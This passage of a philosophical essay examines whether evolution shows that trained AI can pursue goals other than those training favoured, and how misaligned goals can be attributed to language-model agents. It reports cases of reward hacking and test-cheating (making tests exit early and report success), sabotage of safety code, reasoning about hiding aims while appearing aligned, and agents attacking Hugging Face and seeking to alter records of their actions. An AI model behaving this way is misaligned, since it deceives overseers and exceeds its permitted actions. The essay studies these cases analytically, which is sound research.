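As in Nora's case, we can tell the two desires apart by changing what their owners believe. A super-rational being that learned its partner was infertile would lose interest in sex with that partner, unless the sex helped pass on its genes in some other way. It might be keen to donate to a sperm bank. People who learn that a partner is infertile often want sex as much as before. If they also want a child, they may see a doctor, which suggests a second desire, for children. Contraception provides similar evidence, since people who use it have sex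 knowing that it prevents conception.

On Papineau's account, sex with contraception satisfies the desire for sex without serving its further function of producing children, much as sugarless candy satisfies the desire for sweetness without providing energy. The desire was already for sex rather than offspring when every act of sex carried a chance of conception. Contraception changed only how often satisfying it leads to children. On this account, then, desires are normally for something other than what selection ultimately favoured.

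The desire for sex is more like the CoinRun agent's tendency to move right than a desire to reach the wall. Sex leads to conception, and moving right was a means to the coin, whereas reaching the wall did nothing to produce the reward.

### The argument from evolution

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues gave the comparison its standard technical form. They call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score highly on an objective it represents. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because its designer did the searching. If training produces a network that is itself an optimizer, they call it a mesa-optimizer. The network's own objective, its mesa-objective, can differ from the base objective, the standard that training used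 to select it.

In Hubinger and colleagues' illustration, evolution is the optimizer that produced human brains, and its base objective is roughly inclusive genetic fitness, which counts the copies of a gene that spread through its carriers' own offspring and through the help carriers give to others who have the gene. Plants carry out heuristics that selection built into them, while human brains search for ways to achieve their own objectives, so people can do entirely new things, such as building computers. But people tend not to care how common their genes are, so they can do very badly by the measure of genetic fitness. Hubinger and colleagues suggest the decision not to have children as a possible example. In a footnote they call the comparison with evolution an "evocative analogy" and, to some extent, an existence proof, but they rest their case on other arguments.

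"Risks from Learned Optimization" also holds that a mesa-objective depends entirely on a system's internal workings. Papineau would disagree, because he thinks what a desire is for depends on its history. He agrees with the paper about human desires only because he does not count every useful effect in that history as part of what a desire is for.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give the comparison a larger role in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). According to AI Frontiers' summary of the book (2025), they argue that whoever builds superhuman AI will by default lose control of it. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares illustrated one step of the argument with food. Our ancestors' enjoyment of sugar and fat led them to eat healthily, but then people invented Oreos and Doritos. A small difference between what people pursued and what had helped them in "training" became a large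 one once technology improved. Soares sums up the lesson as "You don't get what you train for" and expects something similar to happen with AI systems that are helpful today.

Soares makes two claims in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, the more modest being that people regularly give up some genetic fitness for other things they value. He asks whether you would let someone replace your enjoyment of beautiful scenery with reasoning that served the same evolutionary function better, and whether you would agree to die if something made of your atoms would then spread your genes as effectively as possible. Almost nobody would accept either offer, though a super-rational being would accept both.

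Soares argues that if an AI valued goodness only in the way that people value genetic fitness, the future would not be very good. He grants that people's love for their children may look close enough to valuing fitness, but most parents would still love a child who somehow exchanged a body with genes for one made of silicon. He expects an AI's values to diverge from ours in the same way once it has the power to pursue them to extremes.

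Papineau's theory supports the modest claim, and so does much of evolutionary psychology. A commenter on Soares's essay points out that in the late 1980s Leda Cosmides and John Tooby rejected the view that people are fitness maximizers. They argued instead that people have many separate adaptations, each for something like food, mates or kin. But neither Papineau's theory nor evolutionary psychology supports the stronger claim, which also depends on how far an AI's goals would differ from ours and how much power it would have.

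### Whether fitness was ever the target

Kaj Sotala objects in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength* that evolution did not optimize people for fitness. He imagines a breeder who has 100 moths and likes light ones. Each moth has two copies of a colour gene, which has a light and a dark version. The breeder lets a moth breed if it looks light enough, and each moth that breeds passes on 100 copies of the gene.

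| Moth's two copies | Moths | Moths that breed | Light copies passed on | Dark copies passed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both light | 36 | 36 | 3,600 | 0 |
| One of each | 48 | 36 | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| Both dark | 16 | 8 | 0 | 800 |

The first generation had 120 light copies and 80 dark ones, so the fitness of the light version is 5,400 / 120 = 45 and that of the dark version is 2,600 / 80 = 32.5. As the light version spreads, the average fitness of the moths will rise. But the breeder was selecting for light colour, and it would be odd to describe this as selecting for fitness. The two fitness values measure how strong the selection for light colour was. Sotala points out that the arithmetic is the same if birds do the selecting.

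Biologists and philosophers have defended similar views. *Concepts of fitness and selection* (2013) argues that fitness, under each of its four main definitions, measures the intensity of selection, so one can state the basic theory of evolution without mentioning fitness. But the question is not settled. In *Trait-centered vs. fitness-centered definitions of natural selection*, Jeler describes a literature in which some definitions of selection require differences in fitness, while others require a trait to play a causal role.

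A commenter called leogao replied that the breeder, unlike the birds, chooses a colour and then decides which moths reproduce. In nature, a colour spreads because it helps moths survive and reproduce. For example, dark moths began to do better when soot blackened English cities. Survival and reproduction are therefore better candidates for the target than any particular colour.

A selected-effects theorist can accept much of what both of them say. Fitness is a rate, and a desire doesn't have the function of producing a rate. But leaving offspring is an effect, and desires for sex helped produce it in the past, which is partly why people still have those desires. The argument from evolution therefore doesn't need to mention fitness. It needs only the claim that people now often satisfy these desires without leaving offspring.

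Sotala also argues that natural selection keeps changing direction. Some bacteria make a toxin that kills their rivals, and an antidote to it. Once every survivor is immune, making the toxin wastes energy, and bacteria that have lost it do better. Then the antidote becomes useless too, and after most bacteria have lost it, the toxin becomes useful again. Someone training a network to classify pictures does not keep reversing the standard like this, so Sotala expects trained AIs to stick more closely to what training favoured.

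Another commenter answered that an animal can evolve a conditional trait, such as growing long fur in the cold and short fur in the heat. One could in principle write out all of fitness as an enormous list of such conditions, and selection would have favoured that list all along. Animals don't follow the whole list because a brain that could do so would need too many resources, as Papineau also suggests. This reply weakens Sotala's contrast. Even a constant standard selects for everything that matches it in the cases that come up, and the coin was a constant standard in CoinRun.

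### Whether people still want what their ancestors wanted

Yudkowsky has argued that people's behavior continued to serve reproductive fitness even after the invention of farming, and diverged from it only when new technologies, including contraception, arrived in quick succession. Sotala thinks this history is wrong. Foragers have long limited their families by killing or abandoning infants. Ache parents in Paraguay did this to about a fifth of their children, and in one study of the Ayoreo of Bolivia, 54 of 141 births ended in infanticide. Farmers wanted larger families because their children could work from a young age.

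A desire for sex was never enough to produce surviving descendants. People also had to want to have children and look after them, and they have always weighed these desires against other things. Most people still have these desires. Sotala cites a 2022 study in which 22% of people neither had children nor wanted any, so the other 78% either had children or wanted them. He concludes that people mostly still pursue what selection led their ancestors to pursue.

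leogao agreed that the desires are the same, but said that this was the point of the argument. The same desires used to lead reliably to descendants and now do so much less reliably. Sotala replied by distinguishing two versions of the argument:

1. In the weak version, a goal continues to operate as it did before, even when circumstances change and it no longer serves the purpose behind it.
2. In the strong version, the human case is evidence that an AI's behaviour will by default depart from its intended goal until it is practically unrecognizable.

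He accepts the first and rejects the second. Papineau's account of contraception likewise supports only the first.

As leogao pointed out, old desires can still lead to very new behaviour. For most of history people could do little to eradicate a disease, but they eventually eliminated smallpox out of the same curiosity, altruism and fear of death that their ancestors had. Sotala answered that people in the distant past would have understood the motive. These claims about behaviour and motive are both right. How surprising a system's behaviour becomes depends on its abilities and circumstances as well as its goals, so new behaviour is not by itself evidence of a new goal.

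### Whether evolution got what it selected for

In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, Jake Cannell argues instead that human evolution is an example of successful alignment. He measures success by the number of copies of human genes, and by that measure humans have done more than 10,000 times as well as a typical great ape species. He adds that if intelligence usually made a species stop reproducing, we might expect to find ruins left by extinct intelligent species, and we don't. He admits that this evidence is biased, because we could not be here to look for ruins if our own species had died out.

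His critics reply that selection favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals, whatever happens to the total. Suppose a share x of a population carries a certain gene, and animals without it leave 1.2 − 0.4x offspring each. Carriers always leave 10% more, so selection always favours the gene. When the gene is rare, carriers leave about 1.32 offspring and the others about 1.2, so the population grows and the gene spreads. When every animal has the gene, each leaves only 0.88, and the population shrinks towards extinction.

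Cannell answers that selection also operates between groups and species, and would work against such a gene. It may, but the selected-effects account concerns why one trait lasted when its rivals didn't, and the number of people alive doesn't explain that.

Birth rates don't settle what people want either. One participant in the discussion gave the world fertility rate as 2.3 children per woman, slightly above the 2.1 that keeps a population stable. We can use that figure to judge whether the population is likely to grow, but people could average 2.3 children per woman while wanting mainly sex, or 1.5 while caring about little except their children. Cannell's numbers count against the idea that desires for something other than reproduction must quickly ruin reproduction, but they don't show that people want to reproduce.

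### Genes, brains and weights

*Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* compares evolution and AI training as pairs of algorithms. When engineers train a program to play Pac-Man, an outer algorithm edits an inner one that plays the game. In human evolution, natural selection was the outer algorithm, and the brain ran the inner one. But a brain keeps learning throughout life, while the weights of a CoinRun network stay fixed once training stops.

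Pope's main objection in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) rests on this difference. A brain that made two updates per second would make about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while natural selection would adjust the genes once. The brain's updates depend on its own reward signals and prediction errors, not on how many descendants the person has. Gradient descent, by contrast, edits the network that acts. Pope concludes that it would be unsurprising if people didn't value fitness, and that this is no evidence of how far a trained AI's goals will depart from its training.

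He adds that ancestral and modern people are more like two training runs than one system before and after a change of surroundings, because each brain starts afresh and learns in its own environment. This is right about many tastes, but not every case. A woman who first gets access to contraception at thirty already has her desires, and she can satisfy them in a new way the same day. We could also treat the genome as the trained system. It has changed little since people began to farm, and it now builds brains in an environment where Oreos are easy to get.

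Pope concludes that nobody should cite evolution at all in forecasting AI. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that the same standard would rule out most arguments from past cases, since the mechanism is rarely identical. That objection to the standard is fair, but the analogy is now less needed. It shows that selection can produce a capable agent that doesn't pursue what selection favoured, and experiments such as CoinRun provide similar evidence about gradient descent itself, without the complication of a second learning process.

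That second process also matters to a teleosemantic theory because it can give desires functions of their own, as with Nora's taste for tea. She wants the tea that learning reinforced her for drinking, but this desire differs from the reproductive success that explains why people can learn at all. CoinRun has no such second process, so a closer human parallel would be a desire that departs from what reinforced it. For example, a child whose grandmother always gives her sweets in the kitchen might come to want to be in the kitchen for its own sake.

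Yudkowsky and Soares accept that genes and weights differ, but think the difference makes matters worse. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, an online supplement to their book, they point out that the genetic instructions for building a person had to fit into 3 billion DNA bases, or about 750 megabytes. That left no room for a complete guide to when lying is safe. Genes that made people care about their friends were a simpler way to make them look like good friends. Gradient descent adjusts every parameter directly and can store vast numbers of conversational patterns, so such shortcuts are less necessary. If they are right, an AI could learn to sound friendly without acquiring the concern that usually lies behind friendliness in people. This argument is about gradient descent, and the fact that people use contraception neither strengthens nor weakens it.

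### No one intended reproduction

Goal misgeneralization is a failure to pursue an intended goal, but nobody intended people to reproduce. Soares agrees that evolution can't want anything, but says this isn't reassuring. People don't feel bound by what selection favoured, and an AI might care just as little about what its developers intended.

Natural selection also has no designer who can intervene. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent*, a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, suggests comparing AI training with dog breeding instead. Breeders choose which behaviour to favour and in what surroundings, as developers choose training data and rewards, and most breeds now hardly ever attack people unprovoked. A breeder who notices that the dogs have learned the wrong thing can add situations that separate it from the right one, like the separating levels in CoinRun. The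 essay concedes that a dog's good behaviour might not survive a great increase in its power, since a superintelligent dog might replace humanity with owners who played with it more.

According to the same essay, a genome has no way to represent inclusive genetic fitness, a concept that people took thousands of years to develop. A language model can define that concept on request, and can also represent what its developers want. Papineau argued that we have short-term desires because our ancestors couldn't work out how to pursue reproduction directly. That explanation applies to the CoinRun agent, which saw only pixels, but much less to a model that understands how it is being trained.

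Such a model could become the counterpart of a super-rational being, aiming only at the reward itself. The late versions of o3 that often did whatever they believed the grader would reward were perhaps a step in that direction. Papineau's imaginary beings aim at what selection favoured, so there is no mismatch to worry about. A model that aims only at reward, however, will do what its developers want only if the grader rewards exactly that, and not, for example, reports that merely look good.

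## Attributing misaligned goals to language-model agents

A language-model agent that deletes a company's files may have wanted them gone, or it may have misread its instructions or obeyed an instruction that somebody hid in a web page. Attributing a misaligned goal to the agent means claiming that it has a goal, that this goal helped cause the deletion, and that its developers intended a different one. The CoinRun researchers knew exactly what had earned reward, and they could move the coin to test what their agent pursued. Language models are harder to test because they go through several kinds of training, take many of their goals from a prompt, and can write fluently about goals they don't have. Arghal and colleagues point out that no established method reliably attributes goals to such agents.

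### What each layer of training could add

Developers usually train a chatbot in three stages. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) calls the first pretraining and the other two posttraining.

1. In text prediction, the network learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of one. States inside the network last if they help predict what people write. Tracking what a character in a story wants would help with this, so a model could learn to represent goals without having any.
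2. In fine-tuning on examples, the model learns to imitate good responses to sample prompts. States that used to predict a helpful character's words may now produce the model's own.
3. In reward training, the model writes its own responses, and a person, another model or a program scores them. States can now last because of what the responses achieve.

All three layers of training change the same weights, so one state could acquire functions from each. Feathers probably kept dinosaurs warm before they helped birds fly. Similarly, a state that first helped the model predict what a cheater would do might later cause it to cheat, if cheating earned reward.

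Millière and Buckner warn against concluding that a model only predicts tokens because it began by learning to predict them. Later layers add new functions, and knowing what a system learned from isn't enough to fully describe what it does.

Philosophers disagree about how these layers affect what a model's states are about. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, argues that language models have trouble meeting the teleosemantic requirement of a suitable selection history. It argues that after pretraining, their states represent which words tend to occur together, and that fine-tuning then redirects these states towards the beliefs people express in text and in annotations of the models' outputs. On this account, a state could at first represent which words tend to occur with "tea" and later represent what people believe about tea, without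 ever representing tea itself.

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) argued in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that training on human feedback can give a model's states the causal and historical connections to the world that meaning requires.

An annotator who rewards a model for answering that Canberra is the capital of Australia would have rewarded "Sydney" if she had thought Sydney was the capital. As with the reports scored by appearance, training therefore selects for agreeing with her, and for truth only to the extent that the truth shaped her belief. This supports the ICML paper when people do the scoring, but it doesn't apply when a program scores a model's code by running it, because then nobody's belief about the code affects the score.

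The ICML paper's conclusion is about what models represent, but if it also applies to goals, a model trained on human ratings would aim at what raters believe is good. Coelho Mollo and Millière explicitly say they are not claiming that models have mental properties, so their optimism about meaning doesn't extend to desires.

### Beliefs, desires and intentions

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether language models have internal representations and whether they have stable dispositions to act. They think the evidence for representations is strong. One of their examples is Othello-GPT, a network trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. A separate classifier could read the state of each square from the network's activations, with an error rate of 1.7%. When researchers edited those activations, the network's predicted moves changed accordingly.

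They also argue that training meets the requirements of teleosemantics, because it tends to keep configurations of weights that reduce error. They don't think it matters that mutations are random and changes to weights are not. They may be right, but this doesn't show that training meets Garson's requirement that the things selected compete with one another to persist.

Goldstein and Levinstein are more cautious about goals. Coding agents divide a task into parts, make a plan, run tests and try again when something fails, and it is natural to describe this behavior in terms of beliefs and desires. But the user's prompt sets the agent's objective, each session starts without memories of earlier ones, and the agent's tendencies come from several sources with no clear order of priority. They think the most serious problem may be instability, since a small change in wording can make a model behave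 very differently. In reply, they suggest that each session may create a separate agent with its own desires, or that one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, may underlie all the variation. They leave open whether language models have anything like enduring goals.

On Millikan's theory, it matters less that the objective comes from a prompt. A model that has learned to carry out thousands of instructions is like a planner trained on many goals, so even a goal state it forms in response to a new instruction can have a satisfaction condition. A misaligned goal would then be one the model has across many prompts, or one it forms by interpreting a prompt in a way its author didn't intend.

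The two replies to the problem of instability also have different implications for misalignment. If each session creates a new agent, an act of sabotage is evidence only of what that session's agent wanted, but if every session has the same underlying goal, it is evidence about all of them.

Iwan Williams asks whether language models have intentions, which are more closely tied to action than beliefs are. His paper *Intention-like representations in language models?* examines whether two kinds of internal state have five properties that philosophers associate with intentions. According to the abstract on PhilPeople, these states resemble intentions in many respects but differ from human intentions in important ways. In the *Iwan Williams* episode of the AITEC Philosophy Podcast, he doubts that the question has a simple yes or no answer, because a state can have some of the properties and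 lack others. He mentions the fear of hidden, misaligned intentions as one reason to investigate, but is unsure how much the answer will matter for safety in practice.

Rhyming offers a small example of a state that resembles an intention. Maar et al. (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, changed a model's internal activity at the end of one line of verse, which changed both the rhyme at the end of the next line and the words leading up to it. The effect appeared even in models with a billion parameters. The state fits Millikan's definition of a directive representation fairly well, if its function is to guide the choice of words so that the line ends in the right sound. But a plan to end a line in "-ight" ends when the line does, so it is not evidence of a goal that lasts across conversations.

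Looking inside a model may not be enough to identify its goals. One method classifies an internal state as a belief, a desire or an intention if it has the characteristic functions of exactly one of them. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* argues that "ecological worries" undermine this method in standard cases. For example, a state that guides rhymes in an experiment might do something else when the model writes an email.

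### A model that learned to cheat

In November 2025, Anthropic researchers reported that reward training had led to misbehaviour that nobody had rewarded. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) describe the experiment in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*:

1. They gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat on coding tasks, such as making the test program stop early and report success.
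2. They trained the model with reward on real coding tasks from Anthropic's own training that were vulnerable to these tricks, and it learned to cheat.
3. They tested it in other situations for misbehaviour that the training had not rewarded.

Misbehaviour in these tests rose sharply when the model learned to cheat. When the researchers had it work on code for a safety research project, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time, in ways that would have made cheating harder to detect. When they asked about its goals, half of its responses included reasoning about how to appear aligned while hiding other aims. Safety training on ordinary chat prompts made it behave well in chats, but it still misbehaved as an agent.

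There are at least three possible explanations for the sabotage. The model may have wanted high scores and sabotaged the code to protect its cheating. It may have wanted to do harm. Or it may have behaved as a dishonest AI would in a story, because text prediction had linked cheating with other bad conduct. MacDiarmid and colleagues suspect that such links explain why the misbehaviour spread.

The history of reward supports only a modest attribution of goals. Cheating lasted because it passed tests, so its function could be to pass tests. Sabotage had not been rewarded, so any goal behind it must have got its content in some other way, perhaps from pretraining.

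The model's statements about hidden aims are not decisive either, since a model can write a villain's lines without having the villain's aims. But the reasoning a model writes also becomes input to what it writes next. If a stated aim guides what the model does next, the statement functions as a directive representation. Researchers could test this by editing the statement and seeing whether the model's actions change.

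### The same outputs under different instructions

MacDiarmid and colleagues also repeated the training with an extra line in the prompt that presented cheating as acceptable, a technique called inoculation prompting. The model still learned to cheat, at a rate of over 99%, but it misbehaved 75–90% less in the other tests.

Daniel Tan, Anders Woodruff and colleagues (2025) give a simpler example in *Inoculation Prompting*. They fine-tuned a model on responses written in Spanish and in all capitals. During training, they told the model that it always spoke Spanish. When they removed this instruction, the model answered in English but still in capitals. Spanish and capitals had gone together in every training example, like the coin and the wall in CoinRun, and the instruction determined which of the two the model carried over.

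*Emergent Misalignment*, an earlier paper by Jan Betley, Daniel Tan and colleagues (2025), found a similar effect. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant supplied insecure code without warning the user. The model then gave misaligned answers to selected questions unrelated to code about 20% of the time. When they instead fine-tuned GPT-4o on the same code but with users requesting insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class, the model did not become misaligned in this way.

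Daniel Tan and colleagues suggest that an instruction reduces the pressure on the model to change. Before choosing a token, a network gives each possible token a score z, which it converts into a probability p. When it learns from an example, the push on the correct token's score is

∂ log p / ∂z = 1 − p.

Suppose a Spanish word has a probability of 0.01 without the instruction and 0.9 with it. The push towards Spanish is then 0.99 without the instruction but only 0.1 with it. Because the instruction already makes the model speak Spanish, training changes the weights less.

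These results are a problem for any theory that bases a model's goal only on what caused the reward. In both of Anthropic's training runs, cheating earned points by passing the tests, and the added line did not affect the scoring. On such a theory, both runs selected for passing tests, so both models should have the same goal. But the models behaved differently after training and, unlike the two CoinRun networks with identical weights, also differed internally.

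A teleosemantic theory can explain the difference by including more of the history. Millikan asks how a mechanism produced its past successes. With the extra line, the prompt allowed cheating, so a mechanism for following prompts could have produced it, and that mechanism's goal might be to do as the prompt says. Without the line, the model earned reward by going against what the user evidently wanted, so training may have strengthened whatever mechanism made it disregard users, and the goal of that mechanism might be to pass by any means.

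This is only a possible explanation, and a critic could say that the smaller change to the weights accounts for the results without any appeal to content. One test would be to forbid cheating in a new prompt. If the explanation is right, the model trained with the extra line should be more likely to obey. Either way, the training prompts affect how a model generalizes, so an investigator needs them as well as a record of its outputs and scores.

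### What the OpenAI agents were after

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were taking a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, which evaluates AI systems, judged in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents' main motive was to learn how the test was scored. It used an AI model to look for motives in the reasoning that 100 of the agents wrote as they took part in the attack during its busiest hour.

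| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the test's target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

At least 86 agents must have had both of the first two reasons, so these counts can't show which mattered more. The AI model also assigned each agent a primary motive, which was understanding or getting access to the scorer for about 60% of them and finding solutions or other agents' records for about 30%. METR adds that these two motives were often hard to tell apart, since an agent might want the records for some purpose other than finding a solution.

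The agents' beliefs are better evidence. Many were already very confident that their task was impossible, so they had little reason to look for a legitimate solution. They also believed that the scorer would check their method and reject an answer reached illegitimately. An agent that held these beliefs and wanted to pass would have good reason to find out how the scorer worked.

Misunderstanding is a less likely explanation. In samples of 10 to 30 transcripts, METR found strong evidence that agents often recognized that what they or others were doing was unintended. It found no agent that had concluded the attack was part of the task.

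A wish to help other agents is harder to rule out. Some agents wrote that their work would help others but not themselves, and some risked failing their own test for the group. This counts against the idea that each agent cared only about its own score. But some of the agents that took this risk thought they would probably fail anyway, so they gave up little by taking it. One researcher told METR that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, which could explain why they accepted assignments from one another.

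Even if METR is right about the main motive, learning how a test is scored is usually a means to something else. An agent might do it to pass the test, to earn reward for its own sake, or to gain influence later, so METR's finding doesn't distinguish a reward-seeker from an influence-seeker.

The agents were wrong about the scorer, because OpenAI had not set it up to check how they got their answers. A useful experiment would be to tell similar agents the truth and see whether they lose interest in the scorer, as an agent that only wanted to pass should. But METR could not question the main model, which accounted for about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated it.

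METR also had no time to check the classifications in detail. GPT-5.6 Sol, the AI model that made them, often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and about 5% of the agents in the attack were running on it. However, although the agents wanted to alter the record of their actions, they did not seem interested in disguising their reasoning, which is some reason to take what they wrote at face value.

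The investigation did not cover how training had produced the behaviour, so there is too little evidence to determine these agents' goals on a selection theory. An interpretationist could accept METR's account if it predicts the agents' choices well.

### What an attribution should state

An attribution of a misaligned goal should make clear which parts rest on observation and which on a theory of goals. The table separates the two for METR's case.

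| What to state | Why | The OpenAI agents |
|---|---|---|
| The behaviour | People can check it whatever theory of goals they hold | They sought information about the scorer and knew the attack was out of scope |
| The range of situations | A model may behave well in chats and badly as an agent | One cybersecurity test, over several days |
| The internal evidence | A planner and a bundle of habits can behave alike | Written reasoning, but no experiments on the main model |
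| The training history, including prompts | It can affect both what a goal is about and how behaviour generalizes | Not investigated |
| The rival goals not excluded | Different goals predict different behaviour elsewhere | Passing, reward for its own sake, later influence, helping other agents |

This evidence supports the claims that most of the agents METR classified were probably trying to find out how their test was scored, and that agents often knew they were exceeding their task. Claiming that the model behind them wants reward would require evidence from other situations, and preferably an experiment that changed what the model believed about its scorer. Højmark and colleagues had that kind of evidence for o3, so they could say more about its interest in the grader's approval.
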